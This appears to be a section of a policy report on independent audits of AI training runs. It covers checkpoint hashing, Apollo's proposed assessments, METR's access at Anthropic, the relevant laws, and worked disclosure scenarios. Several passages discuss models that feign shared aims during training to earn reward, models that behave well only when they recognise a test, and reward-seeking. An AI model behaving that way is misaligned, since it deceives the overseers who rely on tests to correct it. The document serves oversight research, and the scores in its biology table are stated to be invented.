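A developer could let auditors test one version of a model and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model. This works only if the developer assigns the identifiers honestly. A hash of the weights is more reliable, because the developer cannot in practice produce different weights with the same hash. But an auditor who can only query a server doesn't have the weights to hash, so software that both sides trust would have to calculate the hash on the machine that runs the model.

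The developer should publish each hash as soon as it saves the checkpoint, because a hash published after a dispute begins proves little about what existed before it. Numbering the records makes it easy to notice if one is missing. The developer also has to promise to keep the files for a stated period, since nobody can examine a deleted checkpoint. Storing these files is the main cost of the policy. For a model with 32 billion weights, 50 interval checkpoints and five stage checkpoints take up 3.5 terabytes, while their hashes take up 1,760 bytes.

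Short documents need an extra precaution. Someone who suspects that a training log contains the entry "added refusal data at step 4,000" could hash that text and check whether the result matches the published hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it, then revealing the string along with the entry.

A seal shows that a checkpoint file has not changed since a certain date. To link the released model to that checkpoint, an auditor would still need to replay the training or at least compare the weights.

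### Training-run assessments

Outside assessors now mostly test finished models. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that they also examine post-training, through three kinds of assessment that require increasingly sensitive or unfamiliar material.

In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests intermediate checkpoints without seeing any training data. Apollo prefers to query the checkpoints directly, but thinks developers could start immediately by running tests that assessors send them. In either case, the assessor needs the models' raw written reasoning. Because developers may worry about running an outsider's code, Apollo suggests having AI agents scan it first.

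A data inspection covers the example answers, the reinforcement learning tasks and graders, and the answers that the model wrote during training. If a checkpoint pretends to share its developers' aims on an assessor's test, the inspection can settle whether it also did so during training, where the pretence could have earned rewards. Checkpoint tests leave that question open. The data can also help show whether the cause was one faulty dataset, which the developer can fix, or a general pressure across hundreds of tasks.

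Apollo suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the training data used between them. An old training run would be another safe place to start, since its secrets matter less. The developer could also run the assessor's search prompts over the data and return only the scores and a few extreme examples.

In a process review, the assessor reads a record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. Apollo expects this to expose fewer secrets than a data inspection. But nobody yet knows how much repeated correction is too much.

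These assessments need not delay a release, because assessors can work while training continues. But Apollo doubts that developers will welcome them as useful, since developers already look for the faults that harm their products. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal. It admits that no established way to test for scheming exists, even with perfect access.

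### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an alignment assessment. It also claims that the training processes Anthropic used were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. Intermediate checkpoints could help an outsider test that last claim.

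Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so their review includes no METR tests of checkpoints or any other models.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

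Private documents were therefore enough to change METR's view of the monitoring, but not to establish whether training had produced a hidden tendency. METR could have looked for one by comparing a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning with later ones. Finding no such tendency would not have ruled out misalignment, but it would have been evidence that did not come from Anthropic's own tests.

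Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change before publication. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had received a wider range of material from Anthropic, including redacted and unredacted drafts.

Better terms followed in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The report also says that Anthropic gave up its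 veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first results of METR's stay appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny does not mention checkpoints, and METR did not need them to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

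METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. The work began in August, so earlier terms may have applied. METR was still able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

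Redactions were less of a problem in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR worked closely with Anthropic and still questioned the company's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

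### Many auditors or a chosen few

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

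Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated well, and a company could get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Published evidence also lets other companies copy safety methods and independent scientists dispute conclusions. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. She contributed to METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for which METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

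Publishing a checkpoint, rather than only evidence, lets anyone repeat the whole analysis and brings in more auditors. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of ten finds it is 89%. In practice, auditors share methods and miss the same things, so the gain is smaller. Deeper access can make up for having fewer auditors. A vetted team whose extra files raise its chance to 60% does about as well as four independent outsiders at 20% each.

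Access also does little for a team that cannot use it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

For a base model whose finished version is already public, these arguments favour publication. The added risk is usually low, and the developer cannot control who examines a published model or what they report. For a dangerous checkpoint, vetted access is the better choice, but the developer should not choose the auditor alone. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, could accredit evaluators. The contract should also fix how long access lasts, so that the developer cannot end it after an unwelcome finding.

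### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws and codes in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to publish a base model or intermediate checkpoints.

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. The Act does not require developers to publish the weights of earlier versions. Qualifying developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

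The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the 6*NT* estimate, pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so post-training could easily have brought the total above that threshold.

Under Article 92, the European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. This is the strongest legal route to a withheld model. But the article mentions access only to the model concerned, not to its base or earlier checkpoints, so a developer might dispute a request for them.

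Developers of systemic-risk models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators access, after release, to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The version with the fewest safeguards can serve as a reference model for studying safety training, although it may come from a separate branch.

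California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge does not specify which files to share.

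The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Tlaie and Farrell point out that it requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data. Legislators could impose a similar duty for checkpoints.

### A small, fully open model

Suppose a university group has trained a model with 7 billion weights on public data and found no dangerous ability that larger public models lack. The group wants outsiders to be able to answer every audit question in the first table of this section.

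The group should publish almost everything. The finished model, the base and five other checkpoints from training stages or reinforcement learning take up 98 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Ten full training states, drawn at random from the run, add 840 gigabytes and let auditors replay the steps that follow each one. The group should publish hashes for every step before drawing the ten, so that it can't change the records once it knows which steps were drawn. Auditors choose steps only after sealing for the same reason.

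Vetted access has little use here except for one adapter, which the group trained to comply with harmful requests when it was testing its audit tools. The group should share that adapter only with other vetted auditors.

### A leading open-weight model with a filtered ability

Suppose a company is about to publish one of the strongest open-weight models. The model learned some dangerous biology from its general pretraining text, and the company removed much of that knowledge during mid-training. The company also trained a comparison model without the removal. Auditors want to know what the removal changed and what reinforcement learning changed afterwards.

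The company fine-tunes every version equally hard to restore the dangerous knowledge, then gives each one 200 test questions. The scores here are invented.

| File | Score after hostile fine-tuning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 40% | Publish, if the company accepts this level of risk |
| Last checkpoint before reinforcement learning | 40% | Publish |
| Base model, after mid-training | 41% | Publish |
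| End of general pretraining | 52% | Vetted access |
| Comparison model without the removal | 75% | Seal, and show to vetted biology experts in a secure room |

With 200 questions, a one-point gap could easily be chance. A 12-point gap would be unusual by chance, and the company couldn't undo a mistaken release, so it should withhold the pretraining checkpoint. Anyone could still study what post-training changed by using the published base and the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, so the company needs vetted auditors only for the question about the removal.

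Few outsiders could run the hostile fine-tuning themselves. When OpenAI faced this problem with its large worst-case experiments, it had outside assessors review its methods and evidence instead. The assessors pointed out gaps that mattered to the decision, and OpenAI addressed them. This kind of review is less independent than the open-ended assessments that the industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes, in which outsiders choose their own methods. The company could add some independence by letting assessors choose the test questions after it has sealed all five models.

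It should also set a date to repeat the test, perhaps a year later. If stronger public models exceed 52% without fine-tuning by then, withholding the pretraining checkpoint will protect very little.

### A closed model

The last company sells access to its model and publishes no weights, so releasing the base model would add a high risk of misuse. Auditors want to know whether reinforcement learning taught the model either to seek reward or to behave well only when it recognises a test.

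The company should publish the hashes of its checkpoints and a short account of how the released model descends from them. Two vetted teams should be able to query five checkpoints and see their full logits and written reasoning: the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning, two from during it, the last before safety training, and the released model. Queries would show whether visible cheating rose and fell. To measure reward-seeking, the teams would have to fine-tune the checkpoints, which they could do on the company's machines without copying any weights.

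If a sharp change occurs in one interval, the company can open the sealed checkpoints from that interval and share the tasks and graders used during it. The teams do not need the rest of the training data to investigate the change, and they need optimizer states only if they want to rerun that part of training without a suspect task.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised something close to this. In a September 2026 pledge that Gyges quotes, he said embedded evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. An outside team could hold Anthropic to the pledge by asking for those five checkpoints and reporting publicly whether it received them.
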